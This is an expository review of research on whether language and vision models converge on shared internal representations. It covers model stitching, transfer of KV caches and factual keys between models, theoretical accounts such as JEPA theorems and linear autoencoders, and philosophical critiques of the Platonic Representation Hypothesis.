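Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used this stricter procedure on three pairs of language models. They fitted linear maps (with a constant added) in both directions, ran a text through the early layers of one model and finished it in the other. The table gives the resulting loss on web text, where lower is better:

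| Pair | Small alone | Large alone | Small into large | Large into small | Large to small and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M, 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 small, medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.66 |

The combined models still predict text, so the later layers can use a converted representation. But no combination beats the small model on its own. This is unsurprising when the large model is the donor, because the map approximates the small model's vectors, and a perfect map would only match the small model's loss. When the small model is the donor, a perfect map would match the large model's loss, but the GPT-2 pair had a loss of 3.08, almost exactly that of the small model alone.

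The last column helps explain why. Chen and colleagues converted the large model's vectors into the small model's narrower space and back again, then let the large model finish. It lost far less this way than it did with the small model's representation. The narrower space therefore has room for most of what the large model needs, but the small model either doesn't compute it or encodes it in a form that a linear map can't recover. (The researchers trained the two maps partly to undo each other, so the return trip says nothing about how the small model normally uses the space.)

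Single directions can also move between models, including steering vectors, which researchers use to push a model's activations towards some behaviour. In the Gemma pair, converted vectors for changing the language of a response worked well for some languages and badly for others, with better results for more common languages. Vectors for general formatting instructions transferred less well. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) likewise conclude in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* that steering vectors converted from small models can guide large ones.

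Chen and colleagues then examined which features are preserved in conversion between the two GPT-2 models. Structural features, such as one that responds to the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently. Features tied to meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. They suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions mostly to represent increasingly specific meanings. That would fit Wu and Khosla's finding that models' representations match least among close neighbours.

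### Handing over a whole text

A harder test is to hand over everything a model has read. As a transformer reads, each attention layer stores two vectors per token, a key and a value, for later tokens to consult. Heo, Shafipour and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families*, converted this store, the KV cache, with linear maps so that a larger model could continue from a text that only a smaller one had read. They report how much of the larger model's usual accuracy remained:

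| Pair | Size ratio | Average of five tests | HellaSwag | Grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B → 32B | 2.3 | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Qwen3 8B → 32B | 4.0 | 88% | 95% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B → 70B | 8.8 | 73% | 94% | 18% |
| Ministral 3 3B → 8B | 2.7 | 76% | 93% | 37% |
| Ministral 3 3B → 14B | 4.7 | 44% | 68% | 3% |
| Ministral 3 8B → 14B | 1.8 | 42% | 59% | 2% |

The pair of models closest in size did worst, so the gap in size does not determine success. Guessing accounts for part of the weaker scores, and when Heo and colleagues subtracted its effect, the last two averages fell to 15 and 11 per cent.

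The Llama pair kept nearly all its accuracy at choosing how an everyday situation continues, but lost most of its ability to solve math problems. The first task probably needs only the gist of a text, while the second needs the exact numbers. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (Rasymas, 2026) found a similar loss of detail. Recall of a specific item hidden in a long text rose from 0.09 to 0.99 once the method also recovered which tokens the donor had read.

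A map's fit is a poor guide to whether it works. Across 12 transfers, Heo and colleagues found a correlation of −0.20 between the share of variance a map explained and the HellaSwag accuracy it preserved. The similarity of the attention layers' outputs correlated more strongly with preserved accuracy, at 0.57. A nonlinear map recovered up to 37 percentage points of accuracy on the Ministral pairs, which Heo and colleagues think is because it moved errors into directions that attention mostly ignores. Csordás and colleagues scored their shallow-to-deep maps by fit alone, so those results warrant caution.

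Caches can also be transferred between models from different families. *Swarm Telepathy* (Gutfreund, 2026) reports success with 12 models from six families. However, the method trains its converter on up to 50 million tokens, so its success is weaker evidence that the models' own representations are alike.

### A rotation and one scale factor

*Plato's Key* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues at Stanford, 2026) provides the best evidence that a very simple map can work between model families. When a model completes "The capital of France is", its early to middle layers build a vector at "France" that later layers use to look up "Paris". The paper calls this vector a key, which is different from the attention keys above. The researchers gave the recipient model "The capital of Germany is", replaced its vector at "Germany" with the donor model's converted vector for "France", and counted a success if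 the recipient answered "Paris".

The conversion from donor A to recipient B is

ẑ_B = μ_B + s R (z_A − μ_A)

Here z_A is the donor's key, and μ_A and μ_B are the two models' average keys. R is the rotation (or reflection) that best lines up the two models' keys for the same facts, and s is the ratio of the keys' overall spreads. Both R and s are calculated from a formula, without gradual training. If the models differ in width, R maps between spaces of different dimension.

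Cheng and colleagues tested 20 pairs drawn from 12 base models, which had no training as assistants. The models came from eight families and had 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. The 8,800 facts covered 16 relations, such as capitals and authors, and each pair's test used only facts both models could recall. The researchers fitted the map on fewer than 5,000 facts, chose the two layers on a second set and measured accuracy on a third. No subject appeared in more than one set.

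The median accuracy was 41 per cent, with a range from 34 to 46. Controls such as random rotations never exceeded 2.2 per cent. The fairest comparison is with the recipient's own vector for "France", which succeeded only 55 per cent of the time, so even a perfect conversion might do no better than about that. One likely reason is that the swap changes a single vector at a single layer, and traces of "Germany" elsewhere can still affect later layers.

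More flexible maps rarely did better than the rotation. A trained neural network did significantly better in one pair and significantly worse in 11. Ridge regression, a linear map fitted with a penalty on large weights, did the same. When the researchers rescaled its output, it did better in four pairs and worse in three. Scale seems to matter a lot. Keeping the rotation but choosing the scale that minimises squared error never helped significantly and hurt in 13 pairs. Unless the fit is perfect, that scale is smaller than s and pulls every key towards the average, so the vectors are closer to the recipient's own but less useful to it.

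A rotation using only 256 principal components from each model kept a median of 74 per cent of the full rotation's accuracy. Converting from model A to B and then from B to C kept a median of 99 per cent of the accuracy of converting directly from A to C, which is consistent with the models sharing one structure rather than each pair having its own similarities. Converted keys also recovered 18 per cent of what Cheng and colleagues call dark memories, facts that the recipient model stores but fails to recall.

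All of this concerns factual recall. A lookup can work with a fairly inaccurate key as long as the key is closer to France than to any other country. The mathematics scores for converted caches suggest that solving a problem in several steps may leave less room for error. A successful rotation also shows only that the recipient can use the donor's distances between facts, not that its own distances are the same.

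### Model size in the Stanford results

In *Plato's Key*, accuracy does not clearly rise with model size. If we rank the 20 pairs by the average logarithm of the two parameter counts, as Murphy and Brostow did in their study of agreement between families, the six smallest pairs average 41 per cent and the six largest 40 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B was the recipient for seven donors. The largest donor, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, had the lowest accuracy, at 35 per cent, while the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 reached 41 per cent.

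The difference in size between the two models doesn't explain much either. Qwen2.5-14B to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a ninefold difference, scored 38 per cent, while Llama-3.1-8B to Mistral-7B, which are almost the same size, had the lowest score, at 34 per cent. Model family made only a small difference, with a median of 43 per cent within families and 40 per cent between them.

Direction may matter more. Four pairs within families appear both ways round, and the transfer from small to large did better each time:

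| Pair | Small to large | Large to small |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, 8B | 45% | 43% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 27B | 45% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, 7B | 43% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 14B | 45% | 37% |

Some of this reflects how well each recipient performs after any swap. When accuracy is measured as a share of the recipient's accuracy with its own vector, the advantage shrinks to 3 or 4 percentage points in the Qwen pairs and reverses in the Llama pair. This result need not conflict with Acevedo and colleagues' finding that a large model's late layers predicted a small model's better than the reverse. Cheng and colleagues used only facts that both models can recall, so any extra distinctions in the large model had little opportunity to affect the results.

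The study doesn't show whether size helps, because every pair includes a model with at least 7 billion parameters. Transfer might improve steeply up to that point and then level off. A direct test would be to repeat the swap between two model families that both range from well under 1 billion parameters to tens of billions, using facts that even the smallest models can state correctly.

### A failure with similar representations

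*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* reports weaker results from Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B. A small trained network converted one model's vector for a question into another model's space. Out of 20 questions, the converted vector was closest to the vector for the correct question 45 to 50 per cent of the time in all three pairs, compared with 5 per cent by chance.

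The converted vectors were much less effective inside the recipient model. Each one was inserted at the end of the prompt "Answer:", and a trial succeeded if the generated text resembled the original question more than the other 19. From Qwen2 to Phi-3, 7 of 30 trials succeeded, compared with none when the inserted vector belonged to the wrong question. No trials succeeded in either pair with Mistral as the recipient.

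Qwen2.5-1.5B transferred well in *Plato's Key*, so the small size of the donors does not obviously explain the failure. This task was harder, because one vector had to represent a whole question in a prompt with no other content. The trials also never gave the recipient its own vector, so Mistral might have failed with that too.

### Has transfer validated the hypothesis?

Two days after *Plato's Key* appeared, Trask (2026) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated* that *Plato's Key* means separately trained networks are "converging on the same neurons". Trask also suggests that companies may be spending billions of dollars to recreate 99.99 per cent of what earlier training runs produced, and that AI capabilities will probably level off once models run out of new concepts to learn.

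The study strengthens one part of the PRH by showing that models from eight families share enough structure for one to use another's representation of a fact. No similarity score could have shown this. But the study doesn't show that the models have the same neurons. If they did, reordering the components of one model's vector would be enough to convert it into another's, whereas a general rotation mixes all the components together.

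The study doesn't support a figure like 99.99 per cent either. The rotation reached about three-quarters of the accuracy of the recipient's own vectors, on facts chosen because both models had learned them. That choice makes sense for testing transfer, but an estimate of duplicated learning would also have to count what only one model had learned.

Another part of the hypothesis is that representations converge as models grow. The study's results don't support this, because pairs of larger models did no better than pairs of smaller ones. All 12 models learned from text, much of it probably the same, and that text could give models of any size a common structure without their representations converging as they grow.

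## Why would scale bring representations together?

Huh and colleagues gave three reasons why larger models should converge. In most later theories, agreement comes from the training data, the training objective or the way training adjusts the weights, and size matters less.

### Tasks, capacity and simplicity

Huh and colleagues argue that the more tasks a representation must support, the fewer representations will work. A layer that only has to separate sports news from politics can arrange its texts in many ways. If it must also preserve each text's tense, names and tone for later layers, most of those arrangements fail. Predicting the next token involves many tasks at once, and more training text adds more constraints.

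All the Pythia models were trained on the same text, so they face the same constraints regardless of size. This argument predicts more agreement among the larger models only because they satisfy more of those constraints. It can fail because tasks constrain what information a layer must hold more than how the layer arranges that information. Huh and colleagues also limit the argument to models that do many things well, since a system that predicts protein structures may have little in common with one that keeps a car in its lane.

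The capacity argument assumes that there is a single best representation. A small network may be unable to compute it, and two small networks may settle on different approximations, while two large ones could both reach it. Within a family, similarity to the largest model should then rise steadily with size, but Pythia-2.8B breaks that pattern. If many representations are instead equally good, a larger network can reach more of them, and extra capacity could make models less similar.

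Huh and colleagues propose that deep networks favour simple ways of fitting their data, and do so more strongly as they grow. If so, two large models trained from different random seeds should have more similar representations than two small ones. The Pythia runs repeated with different seeds stop at 410 million parameters, so they can't test this over most of the family's range of sizes. A preference for simple rules also may not make representations similar, because the same rule from inputs to outputs can be encoded internally in many ways.

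Huh and colleagues also mention that developers' shared preferences and hardware lead them to build similar systems, a cause unrelated to size. This would fit the finding that release date and family predict similarity better than parameter count does.

### What would they converge on?

Huh and colleagues worked out one candidate for the shared representation. In their idealised world, events happen one after another, and each picture or sentence is a lossless record of one event. A network learns to tell pairs of records that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. At its best, the inner product of two records' vectors equals, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

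PMI(a, b) = ln [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ]

P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. Suppose a beach and a dog each appear in 1 per cent of scenes, and they appear together in 0.5 per cent. By chance they would appear together in only 0.01 per cent. The actual rate is 50 times higher, so their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is ln 50, or about 3.9. If pictures and sentences recorded the same events without losing information, these probabilities would be the same for both, so a picture network and a text network would learn the same similarities.

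This derivation hardly depends on model size. The vectors need enough components to reproduce the PMI values, but making the network larger than that requires adds nothing. The lossless condition is also strong because, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge, a picture can't easily convey a sentence about believing in freedom of speech.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers still do not agree on what models converge to. It also argues that capacity is unlikely to explain all the similarity between representations, because a representation depends on the input data as well as the model.

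### A theorem about matched views

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves a version of the hypothesis for joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). A JEPA learns to give similar vectors to two views of the same thing, while an extra term in its objective stops it from giving every input the same vector.

In the theorem, the world has a finite number of states z. Each kind of data m, such as photographs or captions, records a state as g_m(z), and a network f_m turns the record into a vector. Training uses pairs of records whose states are related. If every kind of data pairs the same states with the same probabilities, then

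f_m(g_m(z)) = Q_m h(z)

where h is one representation of the world common to all the networks and Q_m is a rotation or reflection. The proof is short. Photographs and captions are only different labels for the same states, so the photograph network and the caption network solve the same mathematical problem. If that problem has one solution up to rotation, they must find the same representation.

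The conditions are demanding. Each record must identify its state completely, training must reach the exact optimum, and that optimum must be unique up to rotation. Balestriero and LeCun proved this uniqueness for networks whose k vector components are uncorrelated and have equal variance, provided that the k-th eigenvalue of the table of paired states is strictly larger than the next.

If two kinds of data pair states differently, the typical distance between their representations after the best rotation is at most

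(2√2 / δ) · ‖K₁ − K₂‖

K₁ and K₂ are the normalised tables of paired states, and δ is the gap between those two eigenvalues in K₂. In 300 simulated worlds, the actual distance never exceeded 18 per cent of this limit.

The result makes the choice of training pairs very important. Two people might caption one photograph "a dog runs on the beach" and "a puppy plays by the sea". These captions share a scene but few words, so a network that learns to match them has to represent the scene. Two copies of one caption with different words hidden share wording as well as the scene. A network trained on such copies may use part of its vector to represent wording, which a network trained on pictures cannot match. Balestriero and LeCun call the pair of captions good views and the pair of masked copies bad views.

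They argue that next-token prediction also learns from bad views. For a context with vector h followed by token y, its loss is

−⟨h, w_y⟩ + ln Σᵥ exp⟨h, w_v⟩

where w_v is the output vector of token v. The first term pulls the context towards the token that follows it, and the second stops it from matching every token. The two matched items are a text and its own continuation, which come from the same document and have its style and vocabulary in common. The theorem does not cover next-token prediction, so Balestriero and LeCun treat weaker agreement with vision models as a prediction to test.

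### A small model ahead of large ones

For the largest test, Balestriero and LeCun trained three text models of 109 million parameters on the texts of 940 million web images. Each image had its original web text and two machine-written captions. The models differed only in their training objective. The researchers then measured mKNN with the vision model DINOv2 on the 1,024 pictures and captions of the original PRH comparison:

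| Text model | Parameters | mKNN with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched descriptions of one image | 109 million | 0.184 |
| Next-token prediction, same texts | 109 million | 0.111 |
| Masked copies of one text | 109 million | 0.088 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0.118 |
| Llama-3-70B | 70 billion | 0.151 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 0.154 |

The model trained on matched descriptions also scored higher than Qwen2.5-72B under debiased CKA (0.507 against 0.418). In a separate run, a model of the same size trained on only 21.6 million samples of matched descriptions reached 0.109, about what next-token prediction reached after 900 million samples.

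In a smaller experiment on human captions, Balestriero and LeCun checked whether next-token prediction did worse only because it never learned which captions belonged together. Training a next-token model on pairs of captions of the same image raised its mKNN with DINOv2 only from 0.122 to 0.132, while the matched-view model scored 0.232. They also estimated how much of each representation the scene explained, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimates were 0.80 for matched views, 0.66 for masked copies and 0.61 for next-token prediction, which supports their account of why the scores differ.

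The lead over the large language models depends heavily on the machine-written captions. The captioning program processed the images with CLIP, a model trained on pictures paired with text, so its captions carry visual information that ordinary text lacks. When the researchers replaced these captions with paraphrases written without access to the images, mKNN fell from 0.107 to 0.060 in a smaller run. Another run of the 109-million model, with a different training setting, scored only 0.121. The comparison among the three objectives is more reliable because all three models were trained on the same texts, though the researchers tuned the settings only for matched views.

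Size made little difference once the views were matched. Balestriero and LeCun trained models with 11, 33, 109 and 335 million parameters on the same human captions, with only one run per size, and their mKNN with DINOv2 was 0.228, 0.228, 0.233 and 0.227. Size still seems to help ordinary language models, since Qwen2.5's score rose from 0.118 at 7 billion parameters to 0.154 at 72 billion. Huh and colleagues had already noted that scale may be sufficient for convergence without being efficient.

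Balestriero and LeCun also fitted a scaling law. They rotated the picture vectors onto the text vectors and recorded R, the share of 1,000 test pictures whose own caption came out closest:

R = a + d log M + b log(1 + q^α M^β N^γ / c)

M is the number of training samples, N the number of different images and q the share of samples with matched views. The other letters are fitted constants. Fitted to 45 combinations of these quantities, the law predicted 85 new runs with a typical error of 0.009, about the difference between two seeds. Under the law, ten times as many samples make up for halving the share of matched views. The law fails for much longer runs. At 320 million samples, with every view matched, it predicted 0.455, but the result was 0.418.

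Every run used the same 33-million-parameter model, so the law has no term for parameter count and can't rule out an effect of size. But the runs show that agreement with a vision model can rise a long way while size stays fixed, which is why Balestriero and LeCun regard changing the training pairs, and not scale alone, as the way to increase agreement.

Agreement between two models depends on whether their training pairs match. DINOv2, which learned from crops of single photographs, agreed more with another image model trained on crops (mKNN 0.144) than with one trained on different frames of a video (0.132). The Pythia models all learn from the same texts and continuations, so under the theory they could agree closely with one another at every size and still agree poorly with vision models.

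### Shared grammar

Next-token prediction can also produce similar representations of a sentence and its translation. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) showed this with artificial languages in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*. Each sentence in these languages is generated from a single symbol by several levels of rules. Two languages share the upper rules, which stand for meaning, but have different lower rules, which stand for vocabulary and surface grammar.

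The best possible next-token predictor works up from the words to the upper levels, then back down to the next word. Its middle steps therefore contain the structure both languages share, which would explain why translations match best in the middle layers. Small transformers trained on these languages showed the same pattern, even when each model learned only one of them.

Doshi and colleagues found that this similarity grew with the amount of training data. Networks learn the lower rules first, so one trained on too little data never learns the shared levels. If a larger model learns more levels from the same text, size should also increase the similarity, but only until the model has learned them all. This remains a prediction, because the researchers varied the amount of data and not the parameter count. When they added layers, the same pattern spread across all the layers.

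They also subtracted from each layer the part that a linear map could predict from the previous layer. In Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B, this lowered II between translations at most layers, so the content that translations share is easier to detect in what a layer adds than in what it carries forward. A model whose neighbouring layers predict each other very well therefore does not necessarily match translations better.

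### Where more data does not help

The argument from many tasks assumes that enough constraints will determine a representation. *From Plato to Aristotle* gives a case in which they never do. Shi and colleagues studied a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses an input x with a matrix E and reconstructs it with an output matrix W:

output = W E x

For any invertible matrix V, replacing E with VE and W with WV⁻¹ leaves the product WE unchanged. Every output therefore stays the same, but the representation changes from Ex to VEx.

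Suppose three inputs have the representations A = (0, 0), B = (1, 0) and C = (0, 2). A's nearest neighbour is B. If V stretches the first component tenfold, B moves to (10, 0) and A's nearest neighbour becomes C. The output matrix divides the first component by ten, so the network's predictions stay the same.

Training without regularisation (a penalty that favours some weights over others) does not push the network to undo such a stretch. With very small training steps, EEᵀ − WᵀW keeps the value it had in the random starting weights, however much data the network sees. Shi and colleagues compared 48 pairs of runs at each finite sample size and 500 pairs in the limit of unlimited data. No pair agreed on neighbours, on relative distances or under CKA, though the tolerances were strict enough that a CKA of 0.98 would have counted as disagreement.

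Weight decay made agreement reliable from 4,096 training examples upwards. It penalises the squared size of the weights, so it determines how scale is divided between E and W. For example, matching weights of 1 and 1 have the same product as 10 and 0.1, but their squares add up to 2 instead of about 100. The only remaining freedom is rotation, which leaves all distances unchanged.

The data determined what information the representation held. With enough examples, a linear map could convert one run's representation into another's almost perfectly, even without weight decay. A linear map can therefore fully predict each of two models' representations from the other, even when an input's nearest neighbours differ between them.

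Real networks may be less extreme. Shi and colleagues repeated the test on image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output. With 250,000 training images, all 96 pairs of runs without weight decay agreed on which images were neighbours, contrary to the researchers' prediction. But in another test with 500,000 images, all 64 pairs of networks trained with two different contrastive objectives disagreed about neighbours. This counts against the idea that capacity leads networks with different objectives to the same optimum.

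Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, reached an apparently opposite conclusion about weight decay. They explain a theorem from *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) about deep linear networks, which apply one matrix after another. Training on small random batches acts like a slight penalty on large gradients. Among equally accurate solutions, this penalty selects those in which every hidden layer of every network has the same representation, up to rotation and scale, but weight decay breaks this agreement.

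The two results are compatible because the two studies give their networks different kinds of data. Ziyin and Chuang's networks receive the same inputs through different transformations, and weight decay leaves traces of those transformations in the hidden layers. Similarly, one model might receive pictures and another captions. Shi and colleagues' autoencoders all receive data in the same form. Weight decay could therefore help make language models' representations similar to each other while keeping them different from those of vision models.

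None of Huh and colleagues' three mechanisms plays a role in the theorem. Every solution computes the same outputs, so none is more capable or simpler than another in terms of what it computes. Networks only have to be wide enough to compute the target, and extra width or depth has no effect on the result.

Ziyin and Chuang's formulas also suggest why layers might match at equal relative depth. In a simplified case with weight decay and untransformed inputs, layer i of a D-layer network has the representation

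h_i = V^(i/D) x

up to rotation, where V is now the mapping that the whole network has to learn. If V multiplies some direction by 16, a two-layer network multiplies it by 4 at each layer and a four-layer network by 2. Halfway through, both have multiplied it by 4. The deeper network is an exact stretched copy of the shallower one, as Csordás and colleagues proposed for Qwen2.5. Linear networks can't learn new kinds of computation by adding layers, however, so they could never show the alternative.

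### Universal dimensions in vision models

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) looked for properties common to 162 vision models. They showed each model 22,248 photographs of objects and used its next-to-last layer to compute the similarity of every pair of photographs. They then broke each model's table of similarities into 50 dimensions, such as one with high values for animals, and scored how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other models.

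A model's average score barely correlated with its number of parameters (0.08) or its accuracy on a standard classification test (−0.04). Design and the amount of training data made no significant difference either. Among 23 models with the same design and data, training to recognise objects and scenes produced more universal dimensions than training on tasks such as removing noise.

Human raters could not interpret 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4 per cent of the most universal ones. The most universal dimensions mostly grouped objects by kind. Yet universal dimensions contributed no more to a model's similarities than dimensions specific to that model. Mahner and colleagues conclude that convergence is far from complete.

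This is evidence against a simple effect of size, but it doesn't directly test the PRH. Each score averages over matches with models of every size, so large models could agree unusually well with each other and still not score much higher than smaller ones. Huh and colleagues compared capable vision models with each other and found more agreement.

### Useful structure or reality?

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, accept that models trained on large datasets may develop similar useful structures, but they object to inferring from this similarity that models increasingly recover the structure of the world. That inference needs an account of what the models' internal states represent, and similarity scores don't provide one.

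The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a problem about how to determine what a mental state represents. Suppose a brain state becomes active when someone sees a dog, but also when they see a horse in poor light. We can't tell from correlation alone whether the state represents dogs and is sometimes mistaken, or represents "dog or horse in poor light" and is always right. Two models could share this state and score as perfectly similar, and we still wouldn't know which of the two it represents.

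Agreement between representations can also reflect patterns in text more than facts about the world. In Wolfram and Schein's ice-climbing example, many of the shared neighbours contained an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. That pattern helps predict the next word but reveals little about ice climbing.

Landau and Keren also cite the calibration results as a sign that agreement may be spurious, but in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* the agreement on neighbours still rose with scale after correction. More constructively, they suggest studying what a representation does. On one influential view, a state's content depends on its function, which can be acquired through learning, and on how later parts of the system use it. The transfer experiments in *Plato's Key* partly test what a representation does, because the recipient's later layers used the converted vectors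 to look up facts.
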